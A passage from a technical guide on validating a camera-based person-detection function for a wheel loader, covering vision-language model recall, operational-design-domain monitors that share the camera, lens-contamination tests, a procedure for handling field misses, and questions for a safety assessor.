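Even the best model missed more than a quarter of the detailed concepts, although each image was chosen to show its concept clearly. On the street scenes, Gemini found nearly everything, but 29% of what it reported was wrong. On a road, each false report could trigger an unnecessary stop, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

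The instructions mattered as much as the model. With a plain list of concepts, GPT-4o reached a recall of 0.40. Splitting the task among five "experts" and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised recall to 0.73, but used five requests and more than 24,000 tokens of text per image. Asking the model to recheck its own answers lowered recall to 0.36.

Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is insufficient for a stand-alone sensor on a vehicle. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but most of the images show daytime, so the test provides little evidence about performance in a yard at 20 lux. The models are better suited to work without time pressure. The loader's team could use one to search weeks of recorded images for conditions that fit no catalogue entry, and have a person review its suggestions. Overlooking an image matters little there, since the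 condition will probably appear again.

### When the monitor uses the same camera

A serious objection to any monitor that judges the surroundings from the loader's camera is that it relies on the part whose failure it is supposed to detect. If low sun blinds the camera, the pictures may no longer show the rain that should have stopped the machine.

One reply is that recognising a bad picture is easier than recognising a person in it, and DLR's taped lens supports this. Sahu and Carlan also applied a monitor based on activity inside the network, and the miss rate on the remaining snowy images fell from 32.6% to 7.9%. That is still more than twice the original rate, and the monitor is useful only if it does not reject most of the images. Bad pictures are also harder to recognise when the damage leaves the rest of the picture looking normal. A lump of mud in one corner can hide a crouching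 fitter while brightness and edges stay within their usual range. A frozen image shows no visible fault, so the team also needs to check that each picture is new.

Independent sensors don't rely on the camera. In Torens and colleagues' flights, position and attitude sensors supplied the data for the ODD monitor. But both monitors ran on the same computer as the detector, because the researchers had left independent hardware out of the study, and neither monitor was connected to the autopilot. Independent sensors also measure the surroundings rather than the picture, as the runway images showed, so the loader needs both kinds of monitor.

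The manufacturer could also paint a pattern on a part of the loader that is always in the camera's view. If the pattern blurs, the lens is probably dirty, whatever the yard looks like. This checks only the part of the lens through which the camera sees the pattern.

A person can also take over. DLR's concept gives the pilot a warning light and the camera image, but the image has the same blur. A loader driver can turn round and look if the warning comes early enough and the view from the cab is clear.

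Since none of these responses is complete, the team has to test the monitor together with the function. It can thicken the film on the lens step by step and record when the monitor raises the alarm and when the function begins to miss people. If the function begins to miss people when the film blocks 25% of the light, the monitor should have raised the alarm well before that, perhaps at 15%. The same test with mud in one corner of the lens will probably trigger no alarm, in which case the manufacturer needs a cleaning rule or a second camera.

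### What to do after a miss in the field

At the illustrative miss rate of once in 1,850 hours, a fleet of 100 loaders would miss somebody about every 18 working hours. Most of these misses go unreported because the driver brakes in time. The manufacturer therefore needs a log of hard braking when the function gave no warning, as well as accident reports. Sahu and Carlan likewise treat the collection of test data as continuous, with failures that get past the monitor added to the next test set.

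The loader's team could handle each miss as follows:

1. **Protect people first.** Until the cause is clear, the operator lowers the reversing speed or posts someone to guide the driver.
2. **Locate the failure.** The log shows at which step the system lost the person.
3. **Classify the condition.** The team checks whether the condition was inside the ODD and whether the catalogue can describe it. If both are true and the miss rate for that group is no higher than expected, this may be a known weakness. If the catalogue can't describe the condition, it has a gap. If the condition was outside the ODD, the monitor or the instructions failed too.
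4. **Reproduce it.** The team recreates the scene and changes one thing at a time until the miss disappears.
5. **Correct the catalogue.** It adds a factor, splits a level or rewrites an ambiguous definition, then searches old recordings for the same condition.
6. **Restrict the ODD or change the system.** A new catalogue entry protects nobody by itself. A restriction is enough only if the machine or driver can detect the condition and the operator can avoid it.
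7. **Repeat the affected tests.** How many depends on what changed.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New factor or level, same software | New rows; old results stand if the records show the value of the new factor |
| Narrower ODD | Tests at the new limit, including the monitor |
| New threshold in the decision stage | Recorded images, false-stop tests, all rows and a new series for the miss rate |
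| Retrained network | All rows and a new series for the miss rate |
| New camera or mounting | Everything that depends on the image, with new recordings and new monitor limits |

To account for the fogged glass, the team adds condensation as a third level of lens state. This adds 26 pairs, which three more rows can cover. A ban on reversing with a fogged lens would be hard to enforce because the driver can't see inside the housing, so the manufacturer fits a small heater instead. It then repeats row 1 straight from the workshop, runs the three new rows and checks what happens when the heater fails.

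### Questions for an assessor

| Question | Failure behind it |
|---|---|
| Which conditions seen on site fit no catalogue entry? | Fog was missing although the data covered 99.7% of the listed pairs |
| Do results vary within a row, and has anyone explained why? | Condensation caused five misses in twenty "identical" trials |
| Has anyone tested between the chosen levels? | The function passed at 20 and 10,000 lux but failed at 300 |
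| After a failed trial, did the team move the other objects in the scene? | A road marking, not the pedestrian, stopped the vehicle |
| Can two teams set up the same row and produce similar pictures? | One team dimmed the whole lens and the other covered a tenth of it |
| How many different people, days and places stand behind each scenario in the data? | All 400 pictures came from one evening |
| Does the ODD exclude conditions that the recordings show regularly? | More than a third of the runway training images lay outside the ODD |
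| Does the monitor react before the function starts to miss people, even with dirt in one corner? | Height, speed and camera angle were normal while tape blurred the lens |
| After the last field miss, what changed besides the catalogue? | A new entry alone leaves the next fitter unprotected |
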